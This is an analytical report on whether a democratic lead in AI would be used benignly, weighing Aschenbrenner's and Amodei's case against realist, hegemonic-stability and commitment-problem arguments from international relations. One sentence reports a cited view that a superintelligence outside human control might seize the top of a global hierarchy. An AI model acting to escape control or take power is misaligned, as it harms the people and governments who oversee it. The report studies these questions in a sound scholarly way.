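# Would a dominant democracy use AI power benignly? Realist and critical objections from international relations

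## What is claimed for a democratic lead in AI?

Supporters of a democratic lead in AI want the United States and its allies to build the most powerful AI systems first, stay clearly ahead of China through the years in which they expect AI to transform military and economic power, and then use that lead for everyone's good. Under this plan, the democracies would share the medical and economic gains widely and negotiate common safety rules from a position of strength. The best-known supporters are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

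Much of the argument concerns chips and algorithms, but it also depends on an older belief that a very powerful democracy will use its power well and that other countries can see that it will. Scholars of international relations have disputed this belief for decades. American writers stated it most boldly in the 1990s.

### Benevolent hegemony in the 1990s

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving the United States as the only great power. Political scientists call such a distribution of power unipolarity, and the years after 1991 are the standard example. Many Americans wanted to cut the defence budget and turn to problems at home. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, the conservative writers Kristol and Kagan (1996) argued instead that the country should aim at "benevolent global hegemony" and preserve it as far into the future as possible.

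A state has hegemony when it is powerful enough to set the main rules by which other states live. As examples, Kristol and Kagan wrote that Washington influenced how other governments behaved at home and abroad through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and that it kept United Nations sanctions on Libya, Iran and Iraq. Primacy is a weaker idea, which means being clearly the strongest state, whether or not others accept the rules it sets. The United States had primacy in the mid-1990s, when it spent more on defence than the next six major powers combined.

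Kristol and Kagan called American hegemony benevolent because they held that America's moral goals and its basic interests almost always coincide, since Americans are safest and richest in a world of democracies and open markets. They also thought the allies agreed, and that Europe and Japan worried less about American domination than about American withdrawal. Their programme openly included policies meant to bring about regime change in Iran, Cuba or China. When the presidents of Russia and China jointly denounced "hegemonism" in April 1996, Kristol and Kagan advised Americans to take it as a compliment.

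*The Benevolent Empire* (Kagan, 1998) gave a fuller defence two years later. Kagan's best evidence is what the United States did after 1945. It had overwhelming military superiority and, for a time, the only nuclear weapons, but it did not set out to rule the world. It rebuilt Europe and Japan into economic competitors and risked nuclear attack on its own cities to protect them. Citing the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis, Kagan adds that it gave way to its allies so often that some historians think the British were managing the Americans. He calls this enlightened self-interest, not selflessness, because Americans had come to believe that their own prosperity and safety depended on other people's. This is a more serious argument than the word "benevolent" suggests, because it requires only that a state take a broad view of its interests.

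It also answers a real problem, which is that no authority above states can enforce agreements. International relations scholars call this anarchy. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait had no world police force to call and needed other states to choose to fight. Kagan points out that more than 90 percent of the forces that did so were American. In his view, the hegemon does part of what a world government would do. Realists, who hold that states in anarchy put their own security and power first, worry that nobody can police the hegemon either.

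Kagan quotes the claim by Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, that overwhelming power repels other states and drives them to balance against it, but says this was untrue of the 1990s. The Europeans were slashing their defence budgets. If they had really wanted a world of several equal powers, they would have been raising them.

The case's own proponents, though, raised a difficulty for it. In *The Present Danger*, an article from after the Kosovo war, Kagan and Kristol urged Washington to turn what the columnist Charles Krauthammer had called the "unipolar moment" into a unipolar era. They also conceded that foreigners object mainly to American power itself, so a more restrained foreign policy would not end the resentment. If they are right, acceptance has to come from something other than good behaviour. Kagan later suggested geography. According to the Cato Institute's review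 of his book *The World America Made*, he thinks American power frightens other states less because it is far away. That explanation applies poorly to AI, because an ocean offers little protection from a cyberattack.

### The argument returns with AI

Aschenbrenner revived the case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a technological gap. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter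 as much, and could even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before they fired.

Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly for safety. He argues that a country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that it controls its systems, while a country only two months ahead must keep racing. He also wants to use the lead in diplomacy. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return receive the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs. He dismisses an earlier treaty as fanciful because either side could cheat with a secret crash programme, and the prize for cheating would be too large. Realists use the same kind of reasoning from anarchy.

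Amodei published a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He presents it, with many hedges, as his current best guess and calls it an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up fast and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then have military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, a share in the benefits for every country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. In his account, more and more countries would join until even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest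 than fighting a superior foe, and the world might reach an "eternal 1991".

That phrase closely ties the AI argument to the older one, since unipolarity began in 1991. The vocabulary has softened, though the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy would damage US national security, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that other people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei differs from Kristol and Kagan in emphasizing a coalition, but the size of that difference depends on how much say the partners would have. In a January 2025 newspaper article, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), the latter a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote of a "historic advantage" for both the United States and the free world, as though the two were the same.

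The most detailed recent case for a democratic lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. The company argues that democracies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its export controls on chips and stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models by training on their outputs. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it says have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead in capability. It also expects a commanding lead to make the United States and its allies more appealing partners. New partners would enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, and the larger coalition would strengthen the lead. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with the Chinese laboratories, though that does not make the argument wrong. After an Amodei essay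 in January 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition and pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was calling for AI developers to slow down to allow time for safety work, but the lead remained central to the plan. In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. According to Bauschard (2026), in a critical blog post, *The Race to What?*, the essay holds that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In November Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and proposed that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

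### Four premises

Taken together, these texts make an argument with four premises.

1. A lead is attainable. The democracies can get clearly ahead of China and stay there long enough for it to matter.
2. A lead yields power over others, enough to deter them, to bargain with them on good terms and perhaps to defeat them.
3. A democracy would use that power with restraint.
4. Other states would believe this and accept the arrangement.

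People who follow the industry argue mostly about whether a lead is attainable and what it would be worth. The size of the gap changes quickly. In written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that a single Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at several months at least, and cited an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. On whether a lead would bring power, Bauschard asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A country can have the best model and still trail in factories, energy or robots, and a higher benchmark score does not give it the means to build drones.

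These are good questions, but international relations theory has little to add to them. Its objections concern the premises of restraint and acceptance, so the rest of this report examines those two and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the lead arrives and is worth what Aschenbrenner thinks it is.

The AI texts offer less support than Kagan did for expecting a dominant democracy to show restraint. In the most interesting passage, Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and trusts systems that can notice and correct their mistakes. That is a reason to expect a democracy to do better over time, but foreigners have no vote in it and may not benefit from the correction.

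The texts say more about why other countries would accept a democratic lead, but they mix two reasons. Some countries join because the benefits on offer are attractive, while others give in because they can no longer win. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China plainly relies on the second reason, as does the last stage of Amodei's entente. A government that signs because it has no alternative need not believe that the United States will show restraint.

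What that government believes beforehand does matter, while it can still act. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe. A two-year lead looks like a margin of safety to Washington, but Bauschard suggests that Beijing could see it as a shrinking opportunity to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Aschenbrenner sees the danger too. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start, and he wants to offer the deal partly to prevent a last desperate attack.

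### What Amodei fears from democracies

Supporters of a democratic lead recognise the risk that power will be abused. Aschenbrenner writes of a "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, which anybody would find hard to resist. Amodei discusses the risk at greatest length in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize or entrench power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies, including his own.

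Amodei reasons that democracies have so far relied on governments needing many people to carry out orders, because soldiers and officials can refuse. AI tools need very few operators, so a government could get round that safeguard, and he adds that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, necessary against autocracy but capable of attacking the body it protects. He would therefore ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. For autonomous weapons and AI strategic planning, he asks for extreme care and more oversight, perhaps from branches other than the executive. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

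Nearly all of this concerns what a democratic government might do to its own citizens. Amodei does say that if one country's military had such AI and others had nothing comparable, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice, and he wants an international taboo on certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons. But his remedy for the imbalance between countries is for a democratic coalition to prevail, so that it can defend itself and "contain" the autocracies. He also wants to help democratic intelligence services disrupt autocracies from within. He writes far less about what would restrain the coalition in its dealings with everyone else, which is the question critics from international relations have most to say about.

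### Benign, or only less bad?

Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that US dominance would be benign with the claim that it would be less bad than Chinese dominance. Kagan made a version of both in adjacent sentences in 1998, when he wrote that American hegemony was good for much of humanity and better than any realistic alternative. When he discussed America's arrogance and occasional selfishness, he relied on the comparison, asking "compared with whom?"

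The claim that American dominance is benign needs different evidence from the claim that it is better than Chinese dominance. A record of broken promises and destructive wars counts directly against the first claim but much less against the second, because China might have done worse with the same power. Most of the realist and postcolonial objections address the first claim, and a reader who accepts all of them could still hope that the United States stays ahead.

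The claim that American dominance would be less bad than Chinese dominance is easier to defend, but it justifies the strategy only if somebody has to dominate. Kagan argued that the alternative, several equal powers, had a bloody history, with great-power wars in almost every decade of the eighteenth century. Amodei argues that AI may make such a balance hard to keep, because each generation of systems helps to build the next and a leader could keep pulling ahead. He also fears that even a stable balance could leave whole populations under autocracies that they can never overthrow. These are serious arguments, but they are against parity rather than Chinese rule. Anthropic's paper warns that China could overtake the United States, but in its bad scenario for 2028 the Chinese models are still a few months behind the American ones, so the choice it describes is between American dominance and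 near parity.

The sharing half of the plan also needs the stronger claim. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to trust a guarantee of noninterference from a country it could no longer resist, and the argument that American dominance is less bad than Chinese dominance would not reassure Beijing. Countries outside the rivalry might find that comparison more persuasive, but they would still want to know what stops the leader from changing the terms once it has won.

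## Why do realists expect a dominant state to serve itself?

Realists think very little would stop a leading state without rivals from changing the terms once it had won. They can hold this view without assuming bad character. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of an older generation, traced conflict partly to people's desire for power. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), traced it mainly to the situation states are in, so his argument also applies to well-meaning governments.

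Realists start from anarchy, meaning that states have no higher authority to call on for protection. A government has to guess what other governments intend, and even a correct guess may be out of date after the next election or coup. Since a country can lose its independence over a wrong guess, prudent governments look after their own security first, which Waltz calls self-help. They can still be generous, but mostly when generosity also makes them safer or requires little sacrifice.

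Strong states normally keep each other in check. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States could each answer the other's moves or help a country the other was threatening. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz wrote that no other country held the United States in check any longer. He hoped that Americans would show forbearance and let other countries make their own mistakes, and added, "But I would not bet on it." Seven years later, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he quoted that line and wrote that he thought few people would take the bet now.

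Waltz expected the leading state to behave differently without a rival. While the Soviet threat was constant, American policy was fairly constant too, and allies could rely on American protection because protecting them served American security. Without a serious threat, he wrote, a country's policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed". His example is Bosnia, where the United States did little about a genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. The timing of the eventual intervention owed more to American politics than to events in Bosnia, though many people would call the intervention itself a good one.

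The lack of a rival also gives other countries more to fear. "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," Waltz writes. Even if the dominant state acts with restraint now, weaker states will worry about how it will act later. Americans accept this reasoning at home, where their constitution divides power among branches so that they don't have to depend on having good presidents. Waltz asks why unchecked power should be less dangerous between countries than within one. He also points to Central America, where he finds little evidence that the United States restrained itself when nobody could oppose it.

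This gives realists an answer to Kagan's best evidence, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan after 1945. The United States was generous to them while it faced the Soviet Union and needed strong allies. Kagan could reply that it had already shown restraint in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. But the political scientist Nuno Monteiro does not count those years as unipolar, noting in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces across Europe and Asia. If he is right, the post-war record shows how a powerful democracy treats its allies when it has a dangerous rival, and the years after 1991 are a better guide to how it behaves without one.

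### How much power is enough?

Realists agree on most of this but disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz thinks too much power frightens other countries into resisting. John Mearsheimer, whose version is called offensive realism, thinks no government can know how much power is enough, so the safest course is to be far stronger than everyone else. He doubts any state could dominate the whole world, because armies have great trouble crossing oceans against resistance. He thinks the best a great power can do is dominate its own region and stop other states from dominating theirs.

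The United States achieved regional hegemony in the Western Hemisphere. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the conclusion added to his main book in 2014, Mearsheimer expects China to try the same in Asia and the United States to go to great lengths to prevent it. If he is right, a great power will treat others kindly only as long as doing so does not reduce its power.

Christopher Layne argues in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that trusting a hegemon to be benevolent is too risky. Defenders of benevolent hegemony say that a liberal democracy's intentions are easy to trust, and some, notably John Ikenberry, add that a leader can reassure others by working through institutions. President George H. W. Bush told Congress in January 1992 that "the world trusts us with power". Layne replies that when several great powers exist, a government that misjudges one of them can turn to the others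 for help. Under unipolarity it has no other great power to turn to, so it has to judge the leader by what the leader can do.

Layne also thinks that a hegemon must keep suppressing potential rivals to stay dominant. He cites a classified 1992 Pentagon planning document that aimed to stop new great powers from emerging in Europe and East Asia, where America's richest allies are.

Layne and Waltz both wrongly predicted in 1993 that new great powers would soon rise to balance the United States. Layne admits the mistake but thinks China may yet prove the reasoning right. Waltz explains the delay by arguing that earlier great wars left several great powers, which could form a new balance, while the Cold War left only one. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Other countries may have failed to arm because they were unafraid, as Kagan thought, or because they were afraid but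 unable to do anything about it. The claim that a state without rivals shows less restraint does not depend on the failed forecast, but it needs its own evidence.

### Who pays for what the leader provides?

A self-interested dominant state can still do other countries a lot of good. Hegemonic stability theory, which grew out of the economist Charles Kindleberger's 1973 book on the Great Depression, holds that an open world economy needs one dominant state to keep it running. That state supplies a reliable currency, lends in a crisis, keeps its market open when others close theirs and enforces the rules. According to *Hegemonic stability theory*, an empirical assessment of the idea, Kindleberger treats the resulting stability as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped provide it. Each country is therefore tempted to let others provide it, but a state large enough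 to gain more than the whole cost will provide it anyway.

Hegemonic stability theory seems to describe a dominant state that benefits others without needing kind motives. But Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, showed that writers were treating two theories as one. In the benevolent version, the leader pays and smaller states benefit without contributing. In the coercive version, the leader uses its power to make them contribute, much as a government collects taxes.

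In an invented example, naval patrols on a shipping route cost 60 a year and are worth 100 to the leader and 5 to each of ten small states. The leader will pay for them alone, since it gains 40 by doing so. But it could also charge the small states and threaten any that refused with trade penalties costing 10. At a charge of 8, a small state has a net loss of 3 if it pays and 5 if it refuses, so it pays.

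| Charge to each small state | Leader's net gain | Each small state's net gain | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 90 |
| 4 | 80 | 1 | 90 |
| 8 | 120 | −3 | 90 |

The world as a whole gains 90 in every row, whether the leader pays for everybody or makes its partners worse off than if it had done nothing. Evidence that American leadership made the world richer or safer in total therefore doesn't show that it was benevolent. In the middle row, the leader is coercive but still leaves everyone better off, and much of what Kagan defends probably belongs there.

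If a rival power offered the same patrols for 3, the leader could not charge 8 without losing its customers. This illustrates the realist point about unchecked power, but it oversimplifies the Cold War, when both superpowers punished countries that tried to change sides. Still, small states had some choice of patron then, and much less after 1991.

The leader can also stop supplying the good. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates had benefited many countries, but Waltz points out that President Nixon broke with it in 1971 once it no longer served American interests. Joanne Gowa suggests, more hopefully, that a hegemon expecting to deal with the same countries for decades has a reputation to protect. That should restrain an ordinary hegemon, but it would do less to restrain one that expected its lead to become permanent, since it would not need anyone's cooperation later.

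Hegemonic stability theory implies that other countries would lose the good altogether if the leader declined, but this assumes that the remaining states cannot organise themselves, which Snidal questioned. Suppose that the patrols in the example become worth only 50 to the leader, so it will no longer pay 60 alone. If everybody can agree to share the bill, the leader can pay 40 and the small states 2 each. Each small state then gains 3, whereas it lost 3 under the stronger leader. History offers some support for this, since the world economy did not collapse as American dominance faded after 1970, although growth slowed and oil prices and exchange rates became less stable.

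The theory also applies only to goods that nobody can withhold. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), reports that critics had challenged its treatment of free trade as a public good. Free trade can be withheld because a country can lower its tariffs for friends and keep them up for everyone else. Much of what supporters of a democratic AI lead propose to share can be withheld too. If American AI finds a cure and publishes it, the whole world can use the knowledge, and rules that prevent an AI catastrophe protect every country, including those that refuse to sign. But the owner of the model that found the cure can cut off one country's access and keep serving others. The lead-then-share strategy therefore promises some public goods and some goods that the leader could ration, and the leader could withhold the rationed goods from countries that give nothing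 in return for the public ones.

### A peaceful era in which the leader was often at war

The record since the Cold War allows a rough test. Monteiro counted the years that great powers had spent in wars between states since 1816. They were at war 18 percent of the time under multipolarity, when there were several great powers, and 16 percent under bipolarity, from 1946 to 1989. From 1990 to 2011 the United States was the only great power, and it was at war in 13 of 22 years, or 59 percent. It fought over Kuwait and Kosovo and then in Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades account for more than a quarter of the country's time at war, though they make up less than a tenth of its history.

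The comparison makes Monteiro's case look slightly stronger than it is. His figure for bipolarity averages the United States with the Soviet Union, and the Americans did much of the fighting in Korea and Vietnam. The two superpowers had 14 years at war between them, so if all 14 had been American, the United States would have been at war for 32 percent of the period. A rise from 32 to 59 percent is still large, though much smaller than a rise from 16 percent.

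In Monteiro's explanation, the United States can end up at war even if it is only defending existing borders and alliances. When there is only one superpower, a small state that quarrels with it has no other superpower to turn to for protection. The small state also cannot be certain what the superpower wants, so it may build up its own weapons. The superpower tries to stop it, and the dispute can end in war. If the superpower instead withdraws from the world, wars among the other states become more likely.

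William Wohlforth has been the main defender of the opposite view. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful because no great power could hope to win a contest with the United States, so none would start one. Replying to Monteiro in *Article Review 17* (2012), he described Monteiro's measure as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'" and called unipolarity the most peaceful system ever, whether measured by wars, deaths, military spending relative to the economy or the chance that any given person will die in organised violence.

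Wohlforth also conceded that his earlier argument covered only conflict among major powers and depended on the United States choosing to stay engaged in the regions that mattered most. He thought unipolarity had made America's wars possible but not inevitable, so Washington might learn from Iraq as it had from Vietnam. His picture of a peaceful world predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although by then people disagreed about whether the world was still unipolar.

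Both can be right because they measure different things. Fewer people died in war, but the most powerful country fought more often. To judge whether that country was benevolent, we also need to know who its wars harmed. Wohlforth estimates that the counterinsurgency wars in Iraq and Afghanistan account for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. Peace among the great powers greatly benefited Germans and Japanese, but an Iraqi might reasonably think the bottom row of the table better describes their experience.

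It is also uncertain how much of the peace the United States caused. In *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, Mueller attributes it mainly to a general aversion to international war. If he is right, American primacy deserves less credit for peace among great powers, but the United States is still responsible for the wars it chose to fight.

### What changes with AI

Amodei has himself described the goal as a unipolar world. In early 2025 he wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, and the world would be unipolar for at least a while. A realist would see this as the problem, because China's growth had been restoring some of the missing check on American power, and a decisive AI lead would remove it again. A contributor to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) observed that Washington already had its hands full with China, and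 that a country can have great influence with technology that is merely good enough.

In a 2019 book chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Maurizio Tinnirello applies Mearsheimer's kind of realism to AI. Tinnirello discusses the many calls for AI that benefits all humanity, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that superintelligence should be developed only for everyone's good. In the offensive-realist view, such proposals ask competing states to give up an advantage that each fears another will take. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Tinnirello in arguing that a state with a decisive lead could turn anarchy into hierarchy, with itself at the top. They add that a superintelligence outside human control might take that place instead.

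Hierarchy would change the realist argument more than realists usually admit. The self-help argument holds that states act selfishly out of fear, and a state that nobody could threaten would have little to fear. It could safely be more generous than any great power in history. The realist argument would then rest on Waltz's point about caprice, which is that such a state could also safely be careless or cruel, and other countries could not influence its choice. They would depend entirely on the character of its government, which realists advise them never to do.

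The theories of unipolarity also depend heavily on nuclear weapons. Monteiro classes states that can deter the unipole, including every nuclear-armed country, as major powers, and the rest as minor powers. Under unipolarity, America fought all its wars against minor powers. If superintelligence could disable nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner expects, China and Russia would become minor powers too, and the absence of war with major powers would no longer be reassuring evidence in their case.

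AI would also give states new reasons to fight. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and compares this to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Some governments will refuse, if only because they want their own AI in case the leader turns on them. Even at the height of its power, the United States could not dissuade India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A government would find a refusal much harder to accept if it believed that a hidden data centre in a hostile country could endanger everyone. The dispute would follow Monteiro's path to war quite closely, and the leader could sincerely believe throughout that it was protecting humanity.

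### Keep the lead or accept a balance?

Many realists oppose the race for an AI lead, but a follower of Mearsheimer can reject every claim about American benevolence and still want the United States to win. If states cannot know each other's intentions and the strongest state is the safest, Americans should want theirs to be the strongest. By the same reasoning, China should want the lead for itself, and the theory gives outsiders no reason to regard either country's ambition as nobler. Realists can also want the lead without wanting to use it everywhere. Mearsheimer, for example, opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

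This division dates back to at least the 1990s, when The National Interest's *Less is More* distinguished "maximal" realists, who wanted to block the rise of new great powers, from "minimal" realists, who thought this costly, dangerous and futile in the long run. Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, expected American preponderance to last perhaps another decade. He proposed offshore balancing, under which the United States would leave other regions to balance themselves and step in only when they could not. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) falls between the two camps. It concludes that the United States could keep its military lead for a long time if it stayed engaged abroad and accommodated China's economic growth, though this would involve frequent wars. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the United States to keep its lead without accommodating China's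 growth, since both would deny China the chips its AI industry needs.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply the minimal view to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. They argue that the United States is very secure because of its position and nuclear weapons, so a gap with China matters only if it grows large enough to threaten the American homeland. They expect several centres of AI power and do not regard a Chinese one as an existential threat. They would invest in American computing, energy and supply chains and rely less on coercive trade measures, which invite retaliation from China, which controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply.

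Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, and they favour light regulation at home to get there. They base their case for restraint on American interests, as Mearsheimer does his case for pursuing power. They differ from Mearsheimer on whether a rival's lead could ever be decisive. Lonergan and Jensen compare AI to nuclear weapons, which several countries can hold at once without any of them being able to conquer the others. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a cautious realist who cares only about security would also have to worry about coming second.

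Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defences leak-proof, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues also warn that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival's coming advantage. They doubt that Washington or Beijing would attack a nuclear-armed opponent over research that still looks harmless, but think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

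## Can a dominant state make a believable promise to share power?

States sometimes fight preventive wars even though both sides would usually do better to agree on terms and avoid the losses of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains this as a commitment problem. The side that is growing stronger can promise to be moderate later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it has grown stronger.

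In Fearon's version, war can break out even if nobody is greedy or deceived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything two countries dispute is worth 10, of which 1 is for the coming year and 9 is for all the years after. The rival has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 10 percent chance next year, and a war costs each side 2. Fighting today is worth 3 to each of them, so both would prefer an even split worth 5. But next year the rival could expect to win only 0.9 from a war that costs 2, so it would not fight, and the leader could take everything. The most the leader can reliably give is the coming year's share, worth 1, so the rival does better by fighting now for an expected 3.

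In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even if Russia had no wish to conquer Austria-Hungary, it would have pushed harder in the Balkans once Austria had to give way. A Russian promise to hold back would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

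The problem is worse when the concession strengthens the other side. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, seemingly because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a bloody war followed. A country that stopped its own AI programme in return for later benefits would take the risk that Finland refused, because it would give up its bargaining power.

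### How much trust would a rival need?

Under lead-then-share plans, the leader has to keep its promise when it has the least to lose by breaking it. A government that breaks a treaty today can lose trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong that applies Fearon to superintelligence, points out that these penalties disappear if one country gains a decisive advantage, because the others can no longer do anything that matters to it. It would then follow its earlier treaties only as far as it liked. The essay adds that most governments would prefer a rival's superintelligence to risking a nuclear war if the owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone.

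Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems, which would include a dispute over AI supremacy if nobody can divide it. Two countries could draw lots for such a prize and compensate the loser, if the loser could rely on the winner to pay.

A rival does not need to be certain that the leader will pay. In a simple model, score each outcome by how much better or worse off it leaves the rival than today. If the rival accepts the leader's advantage and the leader turns out to be benign, the rival gets *B*. If the leader turns out to be selfish, it gets *S*. If it refuses and keeps competing, it gets *R*. Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader is benign. The rival accepts only if

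*pB* + (1 − *p*)*S* ≥ *R*, or equivalently *p* ≥ (*R* − *S*) / (*B* − *S*).

The scores below are invented.

| Situation | Benign leader (*B*) | Selfish leader (*S*) | Refusing (*R*) | Lowest *p* at which the rival accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 50 | −30 | −10 | 25% |
| Decisive lead in sight | 50 | −150 | −10 | 70% |
| Decisive lead secured | 50 | −150 | −140 | 5% |

A selfish leader with a small lead can do only limited harm, so the rival can risk trusting it. When a decisive lead is in sight, the rival needs far more trust, because it could lose its independence if it is wrong. Once the lead is secure, the rival accepts the leader's promise with hardly any trust, since refusing is almost as bad as being exploited. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect adversaries to come to terms at that stage, and they may be right. But the leader first has to get through the dangerous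 middle period, when its rivals can still act. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect such rivals to consider anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Now suppose that the rival starts with *p* at 75 percent, just above what it needs in the middle period. During a trade dispute, the leader cuts off a partner's access to its best AI models. The rival thinks a benign leader would do this 20 percent of the time, perhaps under pressure at home, and a selfish leader 60 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

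(0.75 × 0.20) / (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 50%.

After one self-serving act, the rival no longer accepts. A real government would also count what it had seen in earlier wars and disputes.

Good behaviour restores trust slowly, because a selfish leader would also behave well while others could still stop it. If a benign leader would perform some generous act 95 percent of the time and a selfish one 80 percent, the leader would need five such acts in a row to bring *p* back above 70 percent. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state expecting to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate now, whatever its later plans. American observers reasoned this way about China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with American-led institutions, but a hostile China would have done the same to avoid provoking resistance too soon. China can now reason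 the same way about a United States that expects a decisive lead in AI.

The model makes the leader's promise look more believable than it is, because it treats the leader as a single person with a fixed character, while democracies change governments. Even if the rival fully trusts the present government, suppose each election has a 10 percent chance of producing one that would break the deal. The deal then has a 73 percent chance of surviving three elections and a 66 percent chance of surviving four. In Fearon's own model, there is no benign type of state, because every state uses the leverage it has.

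### Can a democracy tie its own hands?

John Ikenberry, whom Layne criticised for trusting institutions too much, thinks a democracy can make a believable promise to share power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares the settlements that followed the great wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of such a war suddenly has far more power than anyone else. It can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order they will still support after its advantage has faded. To win their support, it has to calm their fears of being dominated or abandoned.

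In what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, a dominant state accepts limits on its own power, and other states agree to rules that suit it. The dominant state does this out of self-interest, because a settlement that others accept should last longer. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winners cannot use office to make their victory permanent. Good institutions similarly limit the "returns to power" between countries.

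Ikenberry argues that democracies can make this promise more believable than other states can. Their politics are open, so foreigners can see policy taking shape, and allies get "voice opportunities", meaning chances to argue their case inside the leading state's political system before it decides. Alliances such as NATO also become harder to abandon as members organize more of their affairs around them. Autocracies have fewer ways to reassure other states. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments, and Ikenberry sees the Tsar's eccentric personal diplomacy as the most visible example.

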